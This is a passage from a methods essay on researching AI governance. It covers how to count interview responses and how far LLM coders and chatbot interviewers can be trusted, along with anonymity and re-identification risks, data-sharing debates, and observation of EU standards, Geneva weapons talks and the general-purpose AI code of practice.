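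The choice of denominator also affects the reported share, because people in semi-structured interviews skip questions, run out of time or give answers that nobody can classify. In Field and colleagues' study, five of the 25 participants gave no clear view on whether labs would keep the most capable research systems to themselves. Ten of the other 20 thought they would, which is 50% of that group but only 40% of everyone interviewed. Adding the six who thought it would depend on circumstances gives 16, one short of the 17 in the study's abstract. Field and colleagues may have counted a looser version of the claim there, since they wrote that participants expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use.

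The abstract also lists power concentration as one of participants' two most common concerns. In the results, it appears in only 6 transcripts, while the top two concerns appear in 18 and 17. It is safer to cite counts from the results section of an interview study, because the abstract may contain rounded-up figures or use different definitions.

Interviewees may hold a view they never mention. Nineteen of Field and colleagues' participants did not bring up power concentration, but some would surely have agreed that it was a danger if asked. Counts of spontaneous mentions therefore tend to understate how many people hold a view, while counts of choices from a list tend to overstate it. A careful report gives the count, the total and the question together, for instance: "Shown a list of ways that companies influence policy, people in 13 of 17 interviews chose advocacy as one of the most relevant."

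### Language models as coders

Field and colleagues developed their themes by hand but used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into the positions shown in their charts. They gave it each anonymised transcript in a separate session so that one interview could not affect its reading of the next. In their published example prompt, Claude had to choose from "expects internal deployment", "uncertain", "expects public deployment" and no clear position. It also had to copy out the supporting quotes and note whether the position was explicit or implied.

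This design is sensible in several ways, and asking for quotes makes the labels easy to check. But the prompt also told Claude whether the participant worked at a frontier lab, a university or somewhere else, and one of the study's main findings is that lab researchers and academics disagree. If Claude has learned the stereotype of the bullish lab scientist, it might label an ambiguous answer bullish when it comes from a lab and doubtful when it comes from a professor. The published example covers only deployment, but the authors say they adapted similar prompts for the other charts.

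A human coder who had conducted the interviews would also know the affiliations, but with a model the researchers could remove them from the prompt, run it again and see whether the gap shrinks. The first author developed the inductive codes alone, so the study has no figure for agreement between coders. Twenty-five transcripts are few enough for a second person to read them all. With only seven lab researchers in the study, one wrong label changes that group's result by 14 percentage points.

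Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on how closely models match human coders. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to code physics education transcripts that people had already coded. After they adjusted the prompts and settings, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth. When researchers adjust a prompt until the model's codes match the human ones, the agreement score overstates the model's performance unless they then test it on other transcripts.

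*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* reports lower figures for ChatGPT without such adjustment, with a kappa of 0.46 for broad categories and 0.41 for narrower ones. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that the researchers trained on hand-coded examples, reached 0.75 and 0.63. Such training rarely helps with elite interviews, because 17 transcripts seldom contain enough examples.

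In *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds*, a study of opinions on climate change, two human coders agreed with each other more than either did with a GPT model, but the researchers still found "almost perfect" agreement between the model and the humans. They used Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because some of their themes were rare. For the rare code in the invented example above, AC1 would be about 0.89 where kappa is 0.23, so one study's AC1 isn't comparable with another's kappa.

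These tests all assume that the human coders are right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. For each message, the researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the number of codes both applied divided by the number at least one applied. The average overlap was 0.52 between two humans and 0.30 between a human and a model.

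The models had done much worse by the usual standard. But an education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. In the comparisons between a human and a model, the researcher preferred the human's coding 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A ranking based on all the comparisons put two of the models above two of the three humans. For several codes, the researcher preferred the models' reading to one that the humans shared.

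The result depends on one expert's judgment, and the study used teachers' messages to a chatbot, which are much shorter and plainer than an hour-long interview with a former minister. An official's "we took their concerns on board" may mean that the ministry ignored them, and a coder needs to know the official and the ministry to recognize this. Still, the study gives some reason not to treat every difference between a model and a human as the model's mistake. The models were also consistent, since four of them coded the messages twice and their two attempts agreed with a kappa of at least 0.871. But a model can make the same mistake consistently. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research by Ashwin and others in which models over-applied certain categories by more than five to one, and a study that published those labels as counts would have made a rare opinion look common.

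Gaikwad and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini to suggest labels for 49 public documents on AI governance from 19 states, but they did not use models on their interview transcripts, which two researchers coded. Only the team could see the transcripts, and that restriction is hard to reconcile with sending them to an AI company. Confidentiality is a greater concern in research on AI companies, where a transcript from one lab's employee could end up on the servers of a rival or of the employer itself. Researchers who want machine help can run an open model on their own computers, much as Wei and colleagues did with Whisper.

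The North Carolina team also checked the models' work on the documents. One researcher compared every label the team kept with its source, and two researchers coded ten randomly chosen documents themselves. The models matched 97 of their 100 decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.808. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, probably because around nine in ten decisions went the same way. Checking a model's labels does not reveal the passages it missed, and the team acknowledges that a small random sample only partly checks for those. The team relied on its own reading for any claim about whether a rule was legally binding.

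### Chatbots as interviewers

A model can also conduct the interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people by text. Anthropic's researchers give it a research goal, it drafts the questions, and they edit the plan. It then talks to each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, following up on their answers. Afterwards, a researcher analyses the transcripts with it, and a separate AI tool groups them into themes and counts how many participants raised each one.

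The first test covered 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic recruited them on crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, though all had another main job. In a survey alongside the interviews, 86% of the general group said that AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the survey question was put to everyone, while the interviews took different turns and the 69% depends on whether the interviewer raised the subject and how the analysis tool defined a mention.

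Anthropic's instructions to the interviewer included its researchers' hypotheses about each group. Human interviewers usually know their team's hypotheses too, but the hypotheses influence each person differently, whereas they may influence a single model the same way in all 1,250 interviews. Anthropic published the transcripts with participants' consent, so outsiders can look for leading questions and recode the answers, which almost no elite interview study allows. Publication also puts participants' anonymity at risk. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of the scientists' interviews to specific publications.

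In the same test, 65% of interviewees described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's separate analysis of how people use Claude found a nearly even split, with 47% of tasks in the first category and 49% in the second. Anthropic suggests that interviewees may see themselves as more involved than they are, but also that the gap may reflect differences between the people in the two datasets or their use of other companies' AI tools.

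The method has grown quickly. Anthropic has since used the tool to collect answers from almost 81,000 people in 159 countries, in 70 languages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, held 1,058 chatbot interviews with American adults about AI's economic effects, then used a model to extract themes from the interviews and from Reddit posts. Many of the themes matched those in authoritative policy reports. Eleven policy researchers who tried an early version of the analysis tool on other topics saw it as a quick, rough first input to their work. The study did not set out to test whether chatbots are good interviewers.

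The main advantage of using a chatbot for elite interviews would be consistency. It could ask every engineer on a team for the same dates in the same words, so a researcher would know exactly how many people had heard the question. But someone who sat in on a release decision has much more to hide than an ordinary professional talking about their own working habits. A lab employee who worries about a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to type a frank answer into a product made by their employer or its competitor, and a minister who expects an interviewer who has read the drafts may not give a chatbot ten minutes.

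## Anonymity and what it does to verification

Lab staff and officials usually want to agree before an interview on who will learn what they say, whether the interviewer is a person or a chatbot. Journalists and press offices have standard terms for these arrangements. The table compares the definitions that the Associated Press (2024) gives its reporters with the US State Department's ground rules for interviews with its officials.

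| Term | Associated Press | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may use everything and name the source | The reporter may quote the official by name and title |
| Background | The reporter may publish on terms negotiated with the source, who usually accepts a description of their position | The reporter may quote a "State Department official" or "Administration official", whichever the official prefers |
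| Deep background | The reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone | The reporter may present the information only as their own knowledge |
| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the information | The reporter may not use the information in the story |

Deep background causes the most confusion. The State Department's rules let reporters use such information to help present a story, but the next sentence forbids them to use any of it in the story. The Office of the US Trade Representative has almost the same rules without that ban. *Best Practices*, a guide to anonymous sourcing, says even seasoned journalists disagree about what phrases like this mean, and recommends describing the agreement in plain language. A researcher could say, "I may quote you as an EU official, and I won't name your department."

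Researchers should also tell interviewees how they may use information they can't publish. Under the Associated Press's rules, a reporter can take such information to other people and try to get it on the record. An official who spoke off the record may not expect a researcher to ask a colleague about the same meeting a week later.

Chatham House, a London think tank, designed its Rule for meetings, and many dialogues on AI risk follow it. The Rule protects participants' affiliations as well as their names. Some researchers also use it for interviews, as in *Financing conditions of renewable energy projects*, an EU-wide survey whose research team took the Rule to mean that the interviews were anonymous. But an interviewee at Google DeepMind who had agreed to the Rule could fairly object to being called "a Google DeepMind researcher", a label that would be quite normal in an interview on background.

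Researchers also use "confidentiality" and "anonymity" loosely. Confidentiality means the researcher knows who spoke but doesn't reveal it, while full anonymity means not even the researcher knows, as with an unsigned questionnaire. Interviewers nearly always know whom they are talking to, so most interview studies that promise anonymity actually offer confidentiality.

Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015), in *Anonymising interview data*, use "confidentiality" for everything the research team keeps to itself and "anonymity" for the part that concerns people's identities. The distinction matters in practice because changing someone's name doesn't hide what they said, which can still identify them.

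### Why interviewees ask for protection

Lab staff have contracts to worry about, and after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 they may also worry about their jobs. Officials have other reasons to want anonymity. *Interviewing policymaker elites* (Cairney, Williams and Head, 2026) points out that advice to ministers is confidential and that senior officials face scrutiny from the media and formal inquiries.

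Some officials want more than the standard assurances. They may talk only if the researcher doesn't record them, so that they can later deny having said anything. Others will provide background information but don't want to appear even under a generic title. In the experience of Cairney and colleagues, however, most policymakers allow recording once promised confidentiality.

Researchers don't have to accept every request for anonymity. In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press complains that paid spokespeople sometimes ask for anonymity merely because it is inconvenient to have their names attached to official information, and it urges its journalists to push back. If a lab's press officer repeats the company's safety policy and the researcher attributes it to "a person close to the company", the policy appears to have independent support. The researcher should attribute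 it to the company or leave it out.

### What a reader can no longer check

When an interviewee is anonymous, readers have to trust the researcher that the interview took place. The Associated Press requires a manager to know the identity of every anonymous source. By contrast, a university ethics board usually approves the plan for a study but never learns who took part, so nobody outside the research team may know. Invented interviews are probably rare, but readers have no way to spot one.

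A reader also can't tell how an anonymous interviewee knows what they claim to know. "A person familiar with the decision" may have sat in the meeting or heard about it secondhand.

Anonymity also hides the interviewee's motives. TIME's anonymous Commission official, who recalled that OpenAI had seemed afraid of overregulation, had direct knowledge of the meeting. But readers don't know whether the official wanted strict rules for general-purpose AI, which could have given them a reason to present OpenAI's position unkindly.

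Finally, two publications may quote the same person. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, quoted unnamed lab staff in its 2024 report for the State Department, and a reader who finds unnamed lab staff in another study can't tell whether they are the same people. Suppose only ten people at a lab will discuss its safety testing with outsiders, and two research teams each interview five of them at random. On average, 2.5 people will be in both studies, and the chance of no overlap is only 1 in 252. Someone who read both studies would count ten interviewees, when on average there were 7.5.

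Anonymity matters most when one study seems to confirm another, because readers may not be able to tell whether both interviewed the same person. If two officials each remember dates correctly half the time and independently name the same month, they are very probably right. If one such official gives the same month to two researchers, the chance that it is right is still 50%.

### How few people fit a description

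In an invented example, someone at a lab with 3,000 employees tells a researcher, "The tests for biological risk weren't finished when the model shipped." The researcher might call the speaker "a safety researcher at the company", which fits perhaps 150 people. But if only twelve of them test models for biological risk, the topic of the remark narrows the possible speakers to those twelve. If the researcher adds that the speaker used to work in government, there may be two left.

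Replacing an employer's name with "a frontier lab" protects anonymity less than it seems to, because there are only a handful of such companies. If only one of them released a model in the month under discussion, readers who follow the industry closely will quickly identify it from the date.

*Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, a literature review, found that members of an organisation can identify one another more easily than outsiders can. A manager, for example, knows who attended the release meeting and who complained afterwards. *Smart homes, private homes?* drew on interviews with twenty technology researchers, sixteen of them from one university. It warned that pseudonyms might not be enough in such a small community, especially because some quotes depended on the speaker's area of expertise.

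The obvious way to protect anonymity is to say less about each person. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts about how people can understand and challenge the decisions of public-sector AI systems. They chose some participants for their involvement in EU institutions, standards bodies or legislative bodies, but left all demographic and occupational details out of the paper so that participants could speak freely.

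Anonymity does little harm to the parts of the study about what experts mean by "explainability", because there the participants are respondents giving their own understanding. It does more harm when they describe how regulators and designers work together. Someone who has sat on a standards committee is a much better informant about that than a professor who has only read about it, and the reader can't tell which one is speaking.

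Saunders and colleagues had to decide which details to disguise throughout their study of more than 50 people with a relative in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. There are few such patients in the UK, and many of the families know the same doctors. The researchers changed "Southampton" to "South Eastern English city" and a theatre director's occupation to "job in the Arts". They kept one woman's occupation, beauty therapist, because it helped explain her remark that she knew how much it had hurt when a nurse cut her daughter's nails too short.

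They also used what they call a smoke screen, giving one speaker two pseudonyms so that readers couldn't combine two revealing quotations. This protected people who had, for instance, used insulting nicknames for their relative's doctors. In a study of an AI law, the technique could seriously mislead readers, because one official would look like two who agreed with each other. It is safer to publish the more sensitive quotation with no label, as the team sometimes did, provided the methods section explains the practice.

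Researchers can also disguise a participant by changing a detail that doesn't affect the point. *Participant Anonymity in the Internet Age*, a companion article about the same interviews, recommends this for key but nonessential elements of an account. Saunders and colleagues give the invented example of turning a daughter's anorexia into throat cancer. In AI governance, the identifying details are usually the employer, the date and the product, which are also the evidence. A researcher who moves a remark from one lab to another to protect the speaker has published a false claim about the second lab. The Associated Press bans fictional names, ages, places and dates.

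Hiding identities also tends to hide minorities. Saunders and colleagues regret that they usually did not identify gay relationships, and described step-parents simply as parents, because unusual families are easy to recognise. The only lawyer on a safety team, or the only official who voted against a draft, is also easy to recognise. If the researcher removes what is unusual about them, the published account will look more unanimous than the interviews were.

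None of this guarantees anonymity. One participant in the brain injury study found the team's article while searching the internet for information about comas, worked out which pseudonym was his, and linked the article to his Facebook page.

### Re-identification by language models

That participant recognised his own story, but language models can now help strangers identify interviewees. Much of the evidence comes from the transcripts that Anthropic published after the first test of its interviewing chatbot. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those to specific publications. The model she used rated seven matches as very likely, and she rejected one after checking them by hand. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. The others narrowed the search to a group of co-authors.

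Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify scientists from the same set of interviews and reported nine correct identifications. The introduction gives this as "at least 9/125", or 7% of all the scientists, while the results section gives it as 9 of the 33 whose interviews they attempted, or 27%. Their system named 11 people and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. Nine of the 11 names were correct, a precision of 82%.

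If someone has described their past research in an interview, the 27% is the better guide to their risk of being identified. The 7% is the share of the whole dataset that the team identified. It doesn't show that the other 93% are safe, because the team didn't try to identify most of them.

The 82% precision is also uncertain, because with only 11 answers it is consistent with a true rate from about 48% to 98%. Lermen and colleagues judged the matches themselves, since there is no list of the real participants to check against, and they acknowledge that they can't fully verify the accuracy. "At least 9" is therefore too confident. The conference abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives no count and reports only that the system "replicates" the earlier result.

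Lermen and colleagues estimate that they found 50% more matches than Li, nine against six, but they also attempted more interviews. They succeeded in 27% of their attempts and Li in 25% of hers, so the improvement is small. The counts also measure slightly different things, because Li counted links to publications while Lermen and colleagues counted people.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 transcripts and kept 53 for which they could verify a match to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They then tested ways of disguising those 53. After a standard tool had removed names and other explicit identifiers, three AI models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. A method that looked for revealing details in each transcript and rewrote them reduced this to between 0 and 7, while keeping 72% to 76% of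 the information the team thought researchers would want. The test used models available in the first half of 2026, and later models can also be used on any transcript already published.

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts. The company had also advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous, and it described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern University (*Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*) that participants knew their responses would be public and that none were attributed to an individual.

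This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but people can agree to publication without expecting to be identified. The chatbot's script for the general workforce group included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", and Li argues that participants could reasonably have taken the release to be anonymous. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. The company clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

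These results don't apply directly to lab staff. The scientists were easy to trace because they described work that was already public, and a lab employee talking about an unreleased model gives strangers less to search for. But the employee's own company can search its meeting invitations and internal messages instead of the web. The studies also tested whole transcripts, while articles usually quote only a few sentences, which contain much less to match.

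### Remedies

A table of roles, such as Wei and colleagues' breakdown of their 17 interviews into congressional staffers, academics and think-tank staff, shows that the sample included people in a position to know, but not which of them said what. Labelling each quotation with an interviewee number would solve this, but anyone could then collect everything interviewee 4 said and try to work out who it was.

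Describing how a person knows something is often better than giving their job. "An official who attended the meeting" is more useful than "a senior EU official" and may fit just as many people. In its policy on anonymous sources, the San Francisco Chronicle similarly calls terms like "informed source" meaningless and asks reporters to indicate how close the source was to the primary information.

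Researchers could show their transcripts to an editor or another trusted person, an academic version of the Associated Press's rule about managers. That person could confirm that the interviews took place, that the interviewees had the jobs the article describes, and that the quotations are accurate. If the same person checked two studies, they could also report how many interviewees the studies shared, without naming anyone. The consent form would have to mention this person, and some lab staff may refuse to take part if one more person will learn their name. Few editors have time to read transcripts of fifteen hours of interviews, but they could check a random selection of quotations.

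An archive with restricted access lets other researchers read more than the article quotes. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University, for example, stores interview material and allows researchers to limit who can see what they deposit. This works well for many subjects, but AI governance is a small field, and the researchers with the best reason to request a transcript are also the most likely to recognise the speaker.

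Preparing the transcripts also takes a lot of work. Saunders and colleagues spent more than a month of work anonymising 20 interviews, and ran out of resources before they had finished all those they had permission to share. Models that run on the researcher's own computer may reduce this work. In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), two such models found more sensitive details than a human reviewer did, and the better one found over 91%. But one missed detail can be enough to identify someone, and a high detection rate doesn't show that a transcript would withstand an attempt at re-identification.

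Annotating quotations takes less work than depositing full interview transcripts. With Annotation for Transparent Inquiry, a method that the Qualitative Data Repository helped to develop, the author attaches notes to passages of an online article. A note can contain the interview question, a longer extract from the answer, and the author's reasons for reading it that way. The longer extract can show readers whether the quotation left out a qualification that came straight afterwards. Annotation can't prove that the interviewee exists, and longer extracts reveal more about them.

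The Associated Press routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, with rare exceptions when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that the accuracy isn't in question. This rule suits claims about events, such as whether a company asked to delete a clause, as long as the researcher checks whether the second person learned of it independently. It doesn't suit opinions, which the Associated Press doesn't accept from anonymous sources at all. Interview studies of AI researchers consist largely of anonymous opinions. That is reasonable, since the opinions are often what the study is about, but the two-source rule wouldn't help verify most of their quotations.

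Named interviews solve the most problems. When Dean Ball told Statecraft how he had drafted the AI Action Plan, readers could look up his job, consider his interests and ask other officials whether they agreed. But people choose their words more carefully when their names are attached, and those with the most to lose won't take part.

A researcher can still get some of the benefit of a named source from a confidential interview by asking to attribute part of it. At the end of a background interview, Associated Press reporters try again to move some of the information onto the record. An engineer who won't be named criticizing their employer might agree to be named as the source for the date testing began.

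### The dispute over data sharing

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about how much of this material researchers should share with readers. The American Political Science Association revised its ethics guide in 2012 to say that researchers have a duty to share their data and explain how they produced and analysed it. Supporters called the initiative Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT). In October 2014, the editors of 27 journals signed a statement promising to implement it by January 2016.

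Under the statement, authors had to make the data they cited available in a trusted digital repository when the article came out. Authors with confidential material had to tell the editor on submission. The editor could then grant an exemption, impose conditions, or decline to send the article for review.

Supporters of DA-RT argue that readers shouldn't have to take a researcher's findings on trust. Readers can check a statistical result by rerunning the analysis, but to check an interview finding they usually have only the quotations the author selected. Some qualitative researchers who supported DA-RT also thought openness would earn their work more respect from quantitative colleagues.

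In November 2015, more than a thousand political scientists signed a petition asking the editors to delay. Jeffrey Isaac, then editor of *Perspectives on Politics*, had already refused to sign the statement. Many critics objected to the exemption procedure because a researcher who had promised confidentiality would depend on an editor's goodwill before the work was reviewed. They also worried about the safety of people interviewed under repressive governments and the burden on researchers without assistants. Some made a deeper objection, that a transcript doesn't contain everything a researcher learns from meeting someone in an interview, so a person rereading it could not repeat the analysis as a statistician can rerun a regression.

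The association's section for qualitative research then organised a three-year consultation with hundreds of political scientists. Its conclusions, published in 2021, recommended different practices for different methods and settings.

The re-identification results strengthen the critics' argument about safety, at least for complete transcripts. The three AI models that Li and colleagues tested could identify the speakers in 49% to 75% of the vulnerable transcripts, even after redaction of the kind that removes names and places. When the editors signed their statement, it was reasonable to think that such redaction would usually protect the speaker. The results are no argument against explaining how the researcher found the interviewees, what questions they asked and how each person knew what they claimed, because none of this requires publishing a transcript.

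Cairney and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off. An official may say things in an unrecorded conversation that they would never say on tape, while a recording allows systematic analysis that others can examine. Cairney and colleagues leave the choice to researchers but advise making it deliberately, and note that a university may expect recorded transcripts from its doctoral students.

Researchers could test the claims of both sides. Critics fear that asking people to let an archive keep their interviews will make them refuse or say less. Saunders and colleagues offered participants a range of permissions, from access for the project team alone to deposit in an archive, and a study of lab staff could do the same. It could also mention the archive in a random half of its invitations and compare the acceptance rates. If it sent 182 invitations, as Field and colleagues did, and had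 the same acceptance rate, each half would produce about 12 interviews, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

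## Observing AI policy processes from the inside

A researcher who sits in on a meeting can record things that nobody would bring up in an interview afterwards, such as an objection that got no reply. But these notes are even harder for readers to check than a confidential interview, since there is usually no recording and nobody else in the room wrote down the same things.

### Getting a role, taking notes and leaving

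An observer needs a reason to be there that everyone else accepts. The simplest role is to watch in silence. Some methodologists, including those whom *Practices to Improve Teamwork in Software Development During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) follows, call this non-participant observation and reserve "participant observation" for researchers who join in the work.

Researchers cannot always take part in the work they are studying. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) warns that companies may not want researchers to change their code, and that researchers may lack the expertise some software requires. One fieldworker studying the developers of hydraulic-modelling software, which required PhD-level mathematics, documented the software's architecture instead. In a policy committee, a researcher might offer to take the minutes. This would give them a good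 reason to ask people what they meant, but also some power over the official record.

At the other end of the range, the researcher does the same job as the people under study. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked as entry-level analysts in a security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. They trained on the centre's tools and took regular shifts. Their field notes covered routine work, delays and moments of uncertainty, along with memos about patterns they thought they saw. The research team believes that handling the same cases as the other analysts was the key to winning their trust. However, the students were also looking for tasks to automate, because the team wanted to build an AI assistant for the analysts. They therefore probably noticed technical problems, such as slow searches, more readily than conflicts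 between shifts.

Good field notes keep what the researcher saw apart from what the researcher made of it. Suppose a standards committee is discussing a clause under which a company "shall" test its AI system for bias. In a European standard "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An invented note might read:

An observer's note of what they saw might read, "10:42. Company delegate proposes 'should' for 'shall'. Chair asks for objections. Silence, about ten seconds. Two people look at the trade union delegate, who is typing. Chair moves on."

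Inferred: "People expected the union to object. Did she miss it, or had she already agreed?"

The researcher can ask the delegate about the second note over coffee, and the first note remains usable whatever she answers. If the researcher had written only "the union gave way", nobody could later tell whether that was an observation or a guess. Researchers should write up their notes the same day, as they would after an interview, and record anything they missed, such as a conversation in a language they don't speak.

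Researchers also need to plan how they will leave. Someone who has sat on a committee for a year may still receive its emails after the study ends, and the members should know the date on which observation ends.

A silent observer changes the wording of a rule very little but may change how people behave, especially in a group of twelve where everyone can see the stranger writing. People get used to a colleague who does useful work, and they explain things to that colleague that they would never explain to a visitor. But a researcher who participates fully affects the result. If the committee adopts a sentence the researcher proposed, that sentence is poor evidence of what the committee would have done alone.

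### The European standards committee

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and those for the AI Act will cover, for example, risk management, data quality and human oversight in high-risk systems. Under the law, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so changing "shall" to "should" in a standard can matter as much as an amendment in Parliament.

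The committee is too big for one person to observe. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a plenary meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025), and over 1,000 more specialists belong to the national mirror committees, which work out each country's position. An observer in Stavanger would have heard those positions but not seen how the national committees reached them.

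It is hard to find a published study of JTC 21 that reports how many meetings the researcher attended, in what role, and how they kept notes. Researchers have interviewed its experts, and some members have written about their own experience. *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed what's next*, published by the Oxford Human Rights Hub, gives the early reflections of the representative of Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat for a newsletter about the committee's work. These are useful accounts by people who were there to argue for something, but they are not field studies.

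An insider's purpose can also narrow what a source covers. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) covers only standards on which it expects social groups to have a say, and leaves out a significant number that it describes as purely technical. A researcher studying where companies get their way might start with the technical ones. A standard that defines how to measure a system's accuracy can determine which systems pass, and fewer trade unionists and equality lawyers are likely to take part in drafting it. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the vast majority of those involved represent the AI industry and have technical backgrounds.

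Observers need access through a national standards body or an organisation with liaison status, such as Equinet, and must accept conditions. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for lists of JTC 21's participants and got no reply, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned retelling of a Euronews story. The same account describes a code of conduct that keeps participants' names and affiliations secret. If that is right, an observer could publish that a company delegate had proposed "should" but could not name the company, which is the detail a study of corporate influence would most need.

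### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The formal sessions are short. In 2026 the expert group had ten days, from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

Political scientist Ingvild Bode attended the sessions of November 2017 and August 2018. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) combines participant observation of these meetings with two expert interviews and a reading of public statements to study how poorer countries were trying to shape new rules. Each session lasted five days, so at the UN's usual six hours a day she can have watched at most about 60 hours of talks. The article's main text does not give her actual hours, her role in the room or how she took notes.

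Readers therefore can't tell what the observation added. Bode found that the number of pro-ban states making formal contributions rose from five in 2014 to 18 in 2018, but anyone could count those from the meeting documents. Her interviews produced the finding she could not have got from documents. One interviewee recalled that countries of the Global South had at first seen autonomous weapons as a "science fiction issue" that did not affect them directly. Another described scepticism that the talks could achieve anything, since powerful countries would do as they liked. Both interviews took place in April 2017, before either session she observed. Attending probably helped Bode understand the statements, but she does not identify anything specific she learned by being there.

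Reports by campaigners are often a better source for what delegations say to each other. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, publishes accounts of these exchanges. At a 2022 session on autonomous weapons, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, delegates argued over why Russia had nobody from Moscow in the room. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* records that Germany called this a deliberate choice, and that Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would have kept Russian officials out. The delegations work by consensus, so Russia could have blocked an official report that contained Germany's remark. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for a ban on these weapons, which may affect which exchanges it writes down, but Germany and Switzerland made these remarks in public.

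A newer project uses observation more systematically. A team from ACGO, a research project on arms control at the University of Halle, attended the March 2026 session. According to ACGO's *Geneva* (2026), the team collected national positions with a closed questionnaire and also watched the negotiations on the draft text. This would let the researchers compare each delegation's questionnaire answers with the positions it defended in the negotiations. They could see, for example, whether a country that reported support for binding rules then tried to weaken the draft.

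Observers don't see everything, even in Geneva. On 6 June 2024 the chair consulted civil society groups and other observers (an official status there, not a research role) separately from the states. The Red Cross and the campaign groups Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 pointed out that this broke with earlier practice (Varella, 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 2*). States and observers met together online in May 2025, but the group would still hold three other consultations separately (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). A researcher attending with a campaign group would have missed what the states said in their separate consultations.

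The final session of the UN talks on killer robots ran past its last scheduled day and ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report significantly watered down, although a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules. Comparing drafts would show which words were removed. An observer who stayed all night might also have seen which delegations were conferring before each removal.

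Some fieldwork began before the diplomacy. In Duck of Minerva's *Field Reports* (2012), published two years before the UN talks began, an international relations scholar describes a week of participant observation among people associated with a consortium of six ethics centres, who met to discuss the law and ethics of lethal robots. Fieldwork of this kind can record arguments while people are still trying them out, though the researcher can't know at the time which ones will matter.

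### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's code of practice sets out how companies that make general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. The EU's AI Office first leaned towards drafting it in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third in March 2025.

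Here, too, studies that state the hours observed and the observer's role are hard to find. The non-profit Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, was well placed to write one. Its article *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the organisation joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. That was much better access than most researchers had, but the article is about the organisation's contributions and does not set out to explain how the chairs chose between competing comments.

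An observer who attended every meeting on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would have missed much of the argument, because it took place in writing. The chairs explain in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they invited working group members and plenary observers to comment on the draft through a survey. Someone at the meetings would have seen the chairs present a text and take questions, but not the survey answers. A study of the code would need those answers, the successive drafts and interviews with the chairs. Attending the meetings would mainly help the researcher know what to ask.

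### Inside laboratories and research communities

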